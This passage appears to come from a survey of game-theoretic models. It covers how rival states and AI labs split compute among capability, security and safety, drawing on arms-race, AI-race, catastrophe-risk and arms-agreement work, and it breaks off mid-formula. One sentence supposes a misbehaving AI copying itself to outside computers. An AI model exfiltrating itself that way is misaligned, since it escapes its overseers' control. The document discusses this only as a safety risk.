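
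| Each state's position | Security share, fixed prize of 200 | Security share, prize is remaining output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units of compute | 50% | 50% |
| 200 units of compute | 25% | 50% |
| 200 units, each yielding twice the output | 12.5% | 50% |

If the prize is fixed, better AI increases the output a state gives up when it uses a chip for security. A model with a fixed prize therefore predicts that progress in AI will lower the security share even without an agreement, while the basic model predicts no change.

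Pessimism can also benefit both players when the prize depends on how much they arm. In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, players who both plan for the worst put only about 41% of their resources into arms, which leaves more output. If each starts with 100 units, each ends with 59 instead of 50.

So far, every unit of capability compute has been worth the same. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, AI agents divert some compute from useful work, and each remaining unit becomes more valuable to businesses as useful compute gets scarcer. Security compute also takes chips away from production, so we might expect the rising value of the remaining chips to hold security down. An illustrative extension of the basic model gives the opposite result. If a state's output is k^γ, with γ below 1, the security share is

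g/R = m/(m + γ)

With m = 1 and γ = 0.5, each state puts 67% of its compute into security, compared with 50% in the basic model. The last unit of capability compute yields only half as much as the average unit, so a state gives up less by moving it into security, while all of both states' output is still at stake. Even so, each state loses a smaller part of its potential output, 42% instead of 50%.

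### Bidding for the same chips

In the basic model, a higher chip price reduces the number of chips a given budget buys but doesn't change how a state splits them between capability and security, because both uses need the same chips. Suppose chip factories can supply 200 chips this year and two states each spend 100 units of money on them. The price is 1 and each state gets 100 chips. If state 1 raises its budget to 150, the price rises to 1.25, and state 1 gets 120 chips while state 2 gets 80.

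With m = 1 and all output open to dispute, this extra spending leaves each state's income at 50, for the reasons behind the paradox of power, and the additional money goes to the chip makers. If only a fifth of each state's output is open to dispute, state 1's payoff, before the cost of chips, rises from 90 to 106 and its rival's falls from 90 to 74. The rival then has a reason to raise its own budget to 150. That would return both states to 100 chips and a payoff of 90, with chips now priced at 1.5.

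The effect on the rival depends on how quickly factories can expand. If factories could supply any number of chips at a price of 1, state 1's extra 50 would buy 50 new chips and take none from its rival. The rival's payoff would rise slightly, to 92.5, because it has a claim on part of what the new chips produce. A large order therefore harms the rival more in a year of shortage than over a decade in which supply can grow. Clancy and Naugle suggest that a competitor in an arms race may also try to stop a nation from relieving its shortages.

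These calculations treat the states as the only chip buyers. Companies elsewhere also want chips, so a large order by one state would affect more buyers and have less effect on the rival.

### When cheaper compute makes AI safer or more dangerous

When the prize is fixed, chip prices affect the amount of security compute. If chips cost r each, a state competing for a prize worth V buys mV/(4r) of them for security, so halving the price doubles its security compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies the effects of price in a similar contest, but its players are AI developers choosing between performance and accident safety, so the results don't apply directly to security against a rival state.

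Each developer buys compute at a given price and uses x units for performance and y for safety. With some letters changed, performance p and safety s are

p = Bx^β
s = Ay^α / p^t

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly each improves with more compute. The exponent t measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. In the main version, if any developer causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and all developers suffer a further loss. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

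For identical developers, a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if t > α/β. If a developer doubles both its performance compute and its safety compute, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − tβ). Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for t is 1, and that two developers each start with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. The chance that neither causes one is then 81%. If cheaper compute leads both developers to double the compute they put into each use, that chance falls to 75% when t is 2 but rises to 84% when t is 0.5. These figures illustrate the mechanism but are not equilibrium results, because developers would also change how they split compute between the two uses. The paper's introduction reverses the condition, but its derivation and worked example both support t > α/β.

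Nobody knows which side of the threshold real AI is on. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that performance follows a power law in compute. They acknowledge that there is far less research on safety, although some benchmarks show a similar pattern.

Jensen and colleagues also consider a government or cloud company that can charge developers different prices. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its competitors fall too far behind to threaten it and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely. This conclusion depends on the prize being fixed. They note that it does not strictly hold if developers value better AI for its own sake. States with economic uses for AI almost certainly value it that way.

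The best developer to subsidize also varies. When safety gets much harder as performance rises, helping the more productive developer is safer than helping its weaker competitor, but giving no subsidy can be safer still. Helping the developer that fears disasters more can also backfire, because its less cautious competitor is more willing to cut corners in response.

Jensen and colleagues computed these equilibria by repeatedly calculating each developer's best response until the choices stopped changing. They tested the claims at many combinations of parameters but did not prove them. The model takes the price of compute as given, so one developer's orders never make chips more expensive for another.

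*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that extra resources can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size. In its model of competing firms, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Above the critical size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

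### Trading with a rival

Trade can change what is worth fighting over and how much each state can devote to the fight. The illustrative calculations below extend the basic model with m = 1.

Suppose trade raises the output from each unit of capability compute by 25%. If a rival can seize these gains as easily as other output, the security share stays at 50%. But if the gains come from foreign customers who would stop buying after a seizure, only 80% of output is contestable, and the security share falls to 40%. Each state then ends with 75 units of output, compared with 50 without trade. Trade reduces arming most when its benefits would disappear if a state tried to seize them.

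Trade can also change how much states arm by changing the value of a contested asset. If two states dispute a mineral deposit worth 80, each spends 20 on arms. If access to world markets raises the deposit's value to 120, each spends 30. If cheap imports reduce its value to 40, each spends 10. Likewise, a state has less reason to fight over a chip factory if it can buy all the chips it wants at the market price, and more reason if it is under an embargo.

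Trade can increase the compute that states put into security even when the share going to security stays the same. If each of two equal states gains the equivalent of 10 units of compute from trade, each puts 5 of them into security, but each state's payoff still rises from 50 to 55. The leader can lose from trade, however, when its rival is so weak that it puts all its compute into security. With 182 units against the rival's 18, the leader has a payoff of 98. If trade adds 10 units to each side, the rival puts all 10 into security, and the leader's payoff falls to 91. To break even, the leader would need to gain about 21 units when its rival gains 10.

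*Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* examines whether technology transfers are desirable and feasible in a guns-and-butter model with a technology leader and a laggard. In the earlier example, where one state was twice as productive as its rival, the leader ended with 62 and the laggard with 88. If the leader shares its better method with the laggard, each puts 50 units into security and ends with 100. The leader gains more than the laggard, because a more productive rival gives up more output when it arms and also produces more for the leader to claim.

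If the contestable share is smaller, so that each state can reach only a fifth of the other's output, sharing the method raises the leader's payoff from 168 to 180 and the laggard's from 105 to 180. The leader is better off but loses its lead, so a government that cares enough about staying ahead would refuse to share.

Whether sharing benefits the leader also depends on the type of technology. Suppose the states are equally productive, but each unit of the leader's security compute counts for four of its rival's. The leader's payoff is then 67 and the rival's is 33, and sharing the security technology reduces the leader's payoff to 50. General-purpose AI may improve both production and security. If the leader is twice as productive and also has the fourfold security advantage, sharing everything raises its payoff from 88 to 100 when all output is contestable. These examples suggest a leader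 could reasonably want to share some AI systems while keeping cyber tools to itself.

### When the winner also gains the future

The winner of an AI contest may gain more than this year's output. It might set technical standards, for example, or hold a market for decades. Let F be the value of these future gains and A the output from each unit of capability compute. Suppose that security compute decides who gets both the output and the future gains. A state's payoff is then its share of

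A(2R − g₁ − g₂) + F

For equal rivals with m = 1, balancing the gain from an extra unit of security against its cost gives

g = R/2 + F/(4A)

up to a maximum of R. This is an illustrative extension of the basic model. With R = 100 and A = 1, security compute rises from 50 units to 75 when F is 100. Each state can expect half of F, or 50, but its payoff rises by only 25 because the states produce less while they compete for it. If F reaches 200, they put all their compute into security and produce nothing.

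Better technology lowers the security share if it raises current output but not the future prize. If the technology level A doubles while the future prize F stays at 100, security compute falls from 75 units to 62.5, because moving a unit to security now means giving up more output. If F doubles as well, security compute returns to 75. AI progress therefore raises the security share only if it increases the future prize faster than what states can produce now.

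F also depends on how much weight governments give to the future. An income of 10 a year forever is worth 100 today at a discount rate of 10%, but 200 at 5%. In this model, more patient states arm more heavily, although patience can support cooperation when states face each other repeatedly. Expected growth has a similar effect. If the discount rate is 10% and the income grows by 5% a year, F is again 200.

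These results assume that security compute determines who wins the future prize, F. If the lasting advantage goes to the state with the best AI, the prize shifts compute from security to capability. Suppose that security compute still determines who gets today's output, but each state's chance of winning F is its share of total capability compute. With R, F and A at 100, 100 and 1, each state puts 36 units into security, compared with 50 when there is no future prize. Whether high stakes lead states to put more compute into security therefore depends on what a state needs in order to win.

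### How security affects growth

If compute used for production helps to pay for next year's chips, a static model underestimates how much compute a state gives up for security. Suppose a state's stock grows by 40% a year when all of it goes to capability, and by 20% a year when half goes to security. After ten years, 100 units become about 2,900 in the first case and 620 in the second, which is almost four-fifths less.

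Military research can also produce useful civilian technology. Chakraborty (2026), in *The Economics of War*, includes both effects in a model of growth. If b is military spending as a share of output, the annual growth rate is

−0.05 + 0.06(1 − b)(1 + 5b − 60b²)

The first term is capital depreciation. The factor 1 − b is the share of output left for civilian uses, and the last bracket is the effect of military research on productivity. Growth is 1.0% a year with no military spending and peaks at about 1.4% when b is just above 3%. It falls below 1.0% once b exceeds 6.5% and reaches zero at about 9.7%.

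Chakraborty chose the values in the last bracket to produce a hump rather than estimating them from data, so the result does not show that some military spending is good for growth. Without the research effect, even the first unit of military spending lowers growth. The model also covers spending as a share of national output, and even its two-country version leaves out strategic choices. For compute, the corresponding question is how much security work improves civilian AI. If a tool built to find flaws in a rival's networks also helped companies write better software, some of the diverted compute would still contribute to growth.

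### Do leads compound or fade?

Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines when an early lead in AI grows and when it fades. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. The model has two rival economies and includes AI hardware, so it is more relevant to compute than most work on arms. It assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of the AI.

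The model follows gaps between the leader and the follower in the quality of their AI (x), how widely they deploy it (z), their hardware (h) and their income (y). The gaps are logarithms, so zero means equality and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The leader has an extra advantage during an initial head start. Once that has faded, the equations, with some letters changed, are:

dx/dt = ax + β × min(z, h)
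dz/dt = ρx + bz − τ × max(z − h, 0)
dh/dt = μy + ch

Each gap tends to shrink by itself if its coefficient (a, b or c) is negative, and to grow if it is positive. Developers learn how to improve AI from its wider use (β), and better AI leads to wider use (ρ). A shortage of hardware slows deployment (τ), while extra income pays for more hardware (μ). If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap y equals x + z. If investment responds slowly, income gaps take longer to appear.

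With plentiful hardware, a lead fades if a + b is negative and ab is greater than βρ. Suppose a and b are both −0.2. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps eventually halve about every seven years. If β and ρ are instead both 0.3, the gaps eventually double about every seven years. A lead can compound even when knowledge leaks to the follower and AI does not speed up its own improvement.

A hardware shortage limits deployment, but it doesn't guarantee that the follower catches up. If investment responds quickly and a is negative, the lead still compounds when βμ is greater than a(c + μ). With a and c at −0.2 and β at 0.9, the lead fades if μ is 0.01 but compounds if μ is 0.1, because the leader then uses its extra income to buy hardware faster than its advantage wears away.

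Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, fast or slow investment, and most coefficients drawn at random from wide ranges. Depending on the settings, the gap tended to close in 20–24% of runs, and the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's by year 20 in 39–62%. With fast investment, lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs reaching this 100-fold income gap from 46% to 62% but hardly affected how often the gap closed.

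These percentages depend on the range assumed for a, the tendency of a lead in AI quality to reinforce itself, so they should not be read as probabilities. Every value from −0.30 to 0.50 is equally likely, so about 62% of draws are positive, and in this model a positive a always makes the lead compound. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive a. About 1,500 runs should have had a negative a; only 82 of those reached that gap, and more than half converged.

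To get the upper limit of 0.50, Sytsma starts with estimates of how much automation could speed up AI software progress, then assumes that half of this progress matters for overall technology and that a quarter of the speed-up remains a lasting advantage. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.21, and around 41% of draws would be positive. The conversion to a is also flawed, because the calculation gives the amount by which the gap would grow each year, while in the equations a multiplies the existing gap. The two are equal only when x is 1, which means that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

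Sytsma also tests what a follower could do once the leader's income is five times its own. The strongest package combines controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's ability to expand its hardware. In runs that would otherwise reach a 100-fold gap, it prevents that outcome 93% of the time when *a* is negative but only 12% of the time when *a* is positive. Restricting the leader's access to other countries' markets works less well. Even at full strength, it succeeds 19% of the time when *a* is negative and under 1% when *a* is positive. These tests don't cover a leader restricting its follower's chips.

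In Sytsma's model, neither economy can move hardware into security or take the other's output. If both diverted the same fraction of their hardware to security, the ratio between what remained would be unchanged, but the paradox of power implies that the follower would divert a larger fraction. In the earlier example with 120 and 80 units of compute, security spending raises the ratio of the leader's productive compute to the follower's from 1.5 to about 2.3. If leads grow mainly because wider deployment teaches developers how to improve AI, security competition would help the leader pull away. But the contest also gives both states the same income, so if leads grow mainly through reinvestment, security competition would help the follower catch up. Sytsma had to assume ranges for the strength of both learning and reinvestment, so we can't determine from the simulations which effect would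 be larger.

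## Does rivalry also push compute towards making AI safe?

Rivalry leads a state to put more compute into security because security protects its own share of what is in dispute. Safety work, by contrast, prevents accidents and loss of control. If a disaster would hurt every country, the state that does this work gets only part of the benefit. Compute used for safety also can't be used to get ahead, so a careful state may lose to a careless one. Most models of races to build AI therefore find that rivalry lowers safety, though how far depends on how much worse a disaster would be than losing. Most of these models describe companies or unnamed teams, not states.

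### Speed against safety

A small illustrative race shows how this works. Each of n developers splits one unit of compute between speed and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all the compute that goes to speed. The winner gets a prize only if its AI doesn't cause a disaster, and its chance of avoiding one equals the fraction of its compute that it put into safety. If a developer puts x into speed and the others put in Y altogether, its expected share of the prize is

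x(1 − x) / (x + Y)

More speed raises the chance of winning but makes it less likely that the prize survives. For identical developers, the two effects balance when each has a safety share of

n/(2n − 1)

The security shares below come from the guns-and-butter model with m = 1, where a state's security share rises with the number of rivals.

| Number of rivals | Safety share in the race | Chance of disaster | Security share in guns-and-butter |
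|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 67% |
| 5 | 56% | 44% | 80% |

The two models have different prizes, so we can compare only the directions of their results. Decisiveness (m) also has opposite effects in the two models. With two rivals, raising m from 0.5 to 2 raises the security share from 33% to 67%, but if we use the same ratio formula for speed, it lowers the safety share from 80% to 50%.

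If two developers could make a binding agreement, both would go very slowly and put almost everything into safety, and each could expect almost half the prize, compared with a third in equilibrium. But if one developer raises its safety share from 67% to 90% while its rival changes nothing, it wins only 23% of the time, and its expected payoff falls from 33% of the prize to 21%. The chance of disaster falls only from 33% to 28%, because the less careful developer usually wins.

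### How bad is losing?

In this race, a developer that loses is no better off than if there had been a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows losing to be less bad than a disaster. This group of models began with that technical report, which became a journal article in 2016. In its model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s.

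Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. The "enmity" e is 0 if a team doesn't care who succeeds and 1 if another team's success would be as bad as a disaster. A high μ means ability matters more than cutting corners.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1. When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity e eliminates the risk with two teams and reduces it to 60% with five.

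Armstrong and his coauthors also found that information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows its own capability and 42% if each knows both. When capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, because if it took any more, the second team could overtake it by neglecting safety. This is awkward for states that rely on the threat of sabotage to deter a bid for AI dominance, because they need to know how far their rivals have got.

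Enmity fits easily into the small race, where the safety share becomes

n / (n + e(n − 1))

If a government considers a disaster ten times as bad as losing, e is 0.1. The safety share is then 95% with two rivals and 93% with five, so the number of rivals hardly matters when governments fear disaster much more than losing.

That conclusion depends on a state's own caution reducing the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a catastrophe shared by all players drops out of the equilibrium condition, so even an enormous one doesn't slow the race. Suppose state A can deploy a system with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and state B will deploy an equally dangerous one if A waits. A faces the same 10% risk either way, so it only compares winning the race with losing it. The size of the disaster would matter if A could build a safer system than B, or if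 B would wait when A did.

Models also differ in whom a disaster harms. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that in the Armstrong model, a disaster affects all firms equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that ignore safety move faster and spend nothing on it, but only they bear the risk. In that model, a developer's spending on safety protects that developer, much as spending on security does.

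### A rival that has fallen behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race between two states that choose when to deploy a technology and which version to use, not how to split a stock of compute. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which can rise by chance from one period to the next. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1. A state that reaches level 3 can deploy without risk.

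A state that is somewhat behind can be more reckless than one that is level with its rival. In a simplified one-round example, a laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 19% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. Deploying is worthwhile if 0.30 × e > 0.11, where e is enmity, so enmity must be above about 0.37. If the laggard's chance of winning were only 1%, enmity would have to exceed 0.92, so a state that is far behind usually gives up. In one of the draft's examples, a laggard that catches up can achieve the same performance with a 1% risk of disaster instead of 11%.

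This suggests that restricting chips could also make a hostile rival more willing to gamble, if the rival falls behind but remains capable. Stafford and colleagues caution against focusing mainly on changing the size of the gap, since reducing enmity may be more effective. In their model, higher enmity never lowers the risk of disaster.

Making a technology safer can also increase the overall risk. In an example with enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, they hold back at first and use a weaker version if the laggard catches up. Research that reduced the danger of the most powerful version from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely, because the states would start deploying it. At higher enmity, states are already willing to deploy dangerous systems, so the same research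 is more likely to help.

### More competitors and more compute

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, more of the pool goes to speed. The same happens in the small race, where two developers put 33% of their combined compute into speed and five put in 44%.

The effect of extra resources on risk changes sign at the model's critical market size. With few competitors, extra resources may lower the risk because firms can spend more on both safety and speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work.

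An invented example shows why firms above that size still race, even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, every firm would lose 400 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 30% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 70 − 120, or −50, on average. A firm that drops out still expects to lose 120, while one of three equal racers expects to lose about 97. Leaving the race makes sense only if it would cut the chance of disaster below about 24%.

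Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer approach, because its competitors then slow down too. In the small race with two developers, if one could commit to a safety share of 72%, its rival would choose 68%. Both would do slightly better than if they each chose 67%, and the rival would gain more.

Competition can also delay deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may wait too long because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experiments. States could have a similar reason to let a rival test a dangerous system first, if deploying first brings little advantage and an accident would mostly harm the rival's country.

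### Why racing takes 18 months and a common rule 69

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three AI labs that divide their compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research, with safety research fixed at 5%. The "takeoff period" runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new level of capability. A disaster at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

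The labs compete for a commercial prize under Hirshleifer's logistic formula, with arrival dates in place of arms. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. At the margin, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing lab's requirement is about 8.3% a month. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would require only r, or 0.25%. The racing lab's requirement is higher because it counts only a third of the danger it creates and because speed can win it the prize.

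| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row lists inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs use half their compute for capability research, then sets κ so that they would choose that share. The model therefore doesn't predict how fast labs race.

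The 69-month figure is calculated from other values, some assumed and some fitted. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the prize makes up half of what is at stake. Gan fits the rate of safety learning to another judgement from the scenario, that a safety regime would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40%. If racing takes 36 months instead of 18, the common rule takes 84 months. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose to put half their compute into research.

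Because compute keeps doubling, a research share of 0.06% would by month 69 be more compute than the labs' entire stock at the start, so research would not halt completely. The benchmark counts only the labs' final stakes. It leaves out revenue from customers along the way, the benefits the public would lose by waiting, and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so the best rule for society could be faster or slower.

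Raising safety effort without limiting speed has a smaller effect. If every lab had to put 25% of its compute into safety, racing labs would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4%. Labs also increase capability research when safety research becomes more productive. If safety research produced knowledge 25% faster, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% if capability research stayed at 50%, but labs would raise it to 61%, leaving the chance at 66%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

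### Carrying results from firms to states

Gan, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Choi and colleagues study firms. Armstrong and colleagues study teams of any kind, and Stafford and colleagues study states. The results for firms also apply to a state if it gains from being first, is slowed down by being careful, shares the danger with its rivals and can direct how its compute is used. The last condition is doubtful where private companies own the chips.

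Companies and states also face different payoffs. A company can lose no more than its value in a disaster, whereas a government should count deaths and damage across the country. This gives states a lower e and a stronger reason for safety. But a state that loses the race might fear domination by its rival, while a company loses profits. If a government considered defeat twice as bad as a disaster, e would be 2, and the safety share in the two-player race would fall to 50%.

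Some remedies for rivalry between firms don't work between states. Firms can merge, or a government can set one rule for all of them, but no authority can merge rival states or bind them to one rule. Rivalry between states could also weaken their domestic rules. *Against racing to AGI* describes the view that a racing country should avoid rules that slow its own developers while trying to slow its competitors.

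Publishing research raises a similar conflict. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish all their capability findings slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none of them can get ahead. But foreign rivals can read the findings too, so a government worried about its lead would probably object.

### Dividing one stock three ways

None of these race models includes security compute. Let s now be the compute that a state uses for safety, so that R = k + g + s. The following extension of the guns-and-butter model is illustrative. Two equal states contest all their output under the ratio formula, and the chance of avoiding a disaster that would destroy it equals the average of their safety shares. State 1's payoff is

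[g₁ᵐ / (g₁ᵐ + g₂ᵐ)] × (k₁ + k₂) × (s₁ + s₂)/(2R)

With m = 1, each state divides its compute equally among capability, safety and security. If the states could make binding commitments, they would put half into capability, half into safety and none into security. The exact shares depend on the invented formula for avoiding disaster, but we can still use the model to see what takes compute away from safety.

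| Contestable share of output (θ), with m = 1 | Capability | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Cooperative benchmark | 50% | 0% | 50% |

When neither state can take the other's output, they have no reason to arm, but they still put a smaller share of compute into safety than they would if they cooperated, because each supplies all of its own safety compute and gets only half the benefit. As more output can be taken, the additional security compute comes entirely from capability. A state gives up less by cutting production when its rival might take part of what it produces.

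Security does take compute from safety when the contest is more decisive. With m = 2 and all output contestable, each state puts half of its compute into security, a quarter into capability and a quarter into safety. More rivals also reduce safety, because each state gets a smaller part of the benefit from its own safety compute. At m = 1, safety gets 25% of each state's compute with three states and 17% with five.

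The safety share is the same if each state's share of the output depends on its capability compute instead of its security compute. With two states and m = 2, each state then puts 75% of its compute into capability, 25% into safety and none into security. An observer who saw no security compute could wrongly conclude that rivalry wasn't affecting safety.

Some work contributes to both security and safety. For example, locking down a data centre against spies could also stop a misbehaving AI from copying itself to outside computers. Suppose each unit of security compute also provides as much safety as a quarter of a unit of safety compute. With m = 1 and all output contestable, each state puts 44% into security and 22% into dedicated safety. Total protection against accidents is the same as it would be without the overlap, because the states cut dedicated safety work by exactly the amount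 that security now provides.

Other security measures make accidents more likely. Stafford and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded and they couldn't reach him. He knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war by mistake. Suppose each unit of security compute cancels a quarter of a unit of safety compute. A government that accounts for this can keep the same overall protection by raising its safety share from 33% to 40%. If both governments ignore the side effect and keep the equal three-way split, the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 33% to 25%.

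## Can an agreement free compute from security?

The basic guns-and-butter game has a single round. If the two states face each other year after year, each can base its restraint on what the other did before, and a promise to stay unarmed may hold without a court to enforce it.

### Punishing a state that cheats

With m = 1 and 100 units of compute each, restraint pays each state 100 a period and mutual arming pays 50. A state that secretly arms with a single unit while its rival has none gets nearly 200. Suppose both follow a rule known as grim trigger: stay unarmed until the other arms, then arm forever. Let δ be the weight a government puts on the next period's payoff relative to this period's. Restraint holds if

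100/(1 − δ) ≥ 200 + 50δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3. If cheating goes unseen for two periods, the cheater collects 200 twice and the threshold rises to the square root of 2/3, or about 0.82. These figures, like the others in this extension of the basic game, are illustrative.

The thresholds are not very demanding. A government that values next year's payoff at 0.95 of this year's would keep its promise even if cheating took seven years to discover. The contestable share doesn't affect the thresholds, because the gain from cheating and the punishment both scale with it. If a rival can reach only a fifth of a state's output, cheating brings in 20 extra units instead of 100, and the punishment is 10 units a period instead of 50.

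An agreement that allows a little security compute is easier to sustain than one that bans it. If each state may put 10 units into security, each ends with 90, and a cheater's best payoff is about 121 instead of 200. The minimum δ needed to sustain the agreement falls to 0.43. The cap still frees 40 of the 50 units that each state would otherwise put into security.

All of this assumes that the victim can still punish the cheater afterwards. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls the difficulty the power shift problem: a promise has to bind a state in a future where it may be far stronger than it is now, and its rivals may have few chances to hold it to account. Suppose one round of successful cheating has a probability q of giving the cheater lasting dominance, worth 200 a period forever. Restraint then requires

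δ(1 − q) ≥ 2/3

Once q is above one-third, no amount of patience is enough.

Patience can also increase arming, as it did when security compute decided who won a future prize. *Can the Shadow of the Future Harm Cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) found the same effect among rivals when winning today strengthens the winner's position tomorrow. Suppose the shares the states win today also decide who gets a prize of 100 next period. By the formula for future stakes, a δ of 0.9 raises each state's security compute from 50 units to 72.5. The same δ would be more than high enough to sustain disarmament under grim trigger. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a state that loses a round gets another chance.

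### Arming just enough to deter

In Powell's 1993 model, states can keep the peace without disarming if each arms just enough that the other gains nothing by attacking. In a small illustrative version for compute, each state keeps its own output in peacetime. A state that attacks first raises its security compute to the best level for winning. The war destroys part of both states' output, and the ratio formula with m = 1 determines who gets the rest.

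| Output that a war destroys | Security compute each state needs | Output each state keeps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 25 | 75 |
| 25% | 10 | 90 |
| 50% | 0 | 100 |

If war destroys nothing, deterrence takes as much security compute as the basic model predicts. The more destructive war is, the more compute the states can safely devote to capability. Neither state cuts its security compute below the level needed for deterrence, because the other would see the cut and prepare an attack.

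*Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) reaches a less peaceful result. In its model, countries choose their arms and then decide whether to fight. If the losses from war are neither very small nor very large, no fixed pair of arsenals is stable. Countries choose unpredictably among low, high and deterrent levels of arms, and sometimes go to war when their levels differ.

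The example in the table suggests why. Suppose war destroys a quarter of output and a state expects its rival to have 10 units of security compute. The state can cut its own from 10 to 6, because the rival's 10 units wouldn't be enough to make attacking profitable. But if the rival expected that cut, the rival would do better to arm heavily and attack. Powell's equilibrium avoids this only if each state can see the other's arms in time to respond. Compute doesn't meet that condition well because it is easy to reassign.

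### Which payoffs favour racing, and which a pause?

Most proposals for AI agreements would restrain capability instead of security compute. RAND models two countries that each develop AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

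(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For example, if A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the left side is 16. Each country expects 60 if both stay at the baseline. When c is 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 66, so both accelerate and each expects 50. When c is 20, a country that accelerates alone expects only 56, so staying at the baseline is an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, however large c is, because once one country accelerates, both lose the full c, and the other loses nothing more by accelerating too.

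RAND also lets the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Suppose that accelerating once leads both to accelerate from then on, and that profits along the way are the same at either pace. RAND's condition for restraint then reduces to

c > (chance that AGI arrives in a round) × (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If that chance is 10%, c has to exceed only 1.6 in the example, rather than 16. At 50%, c has to exceed 8. An agreement would therefore be easiest to keep while AGI is distant, and the temptation to break it would grow as AGI approached. RAND holds the chance fixed and suggests letting it vary in future work.

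*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not had peer review, makes the danger depend on how careful the winner was. A cautious state can then protect itself by winning, so pausing may be its best choice even against a rival that races. A safe win is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, and losing control of superintelligence costs C. A winner that raced avoids catastrophe with probability s, which the paper sets at 0.85. For two equal states, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses if

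C ≥ W(1 − e^(−b)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1

and the best reply to a rival that races if

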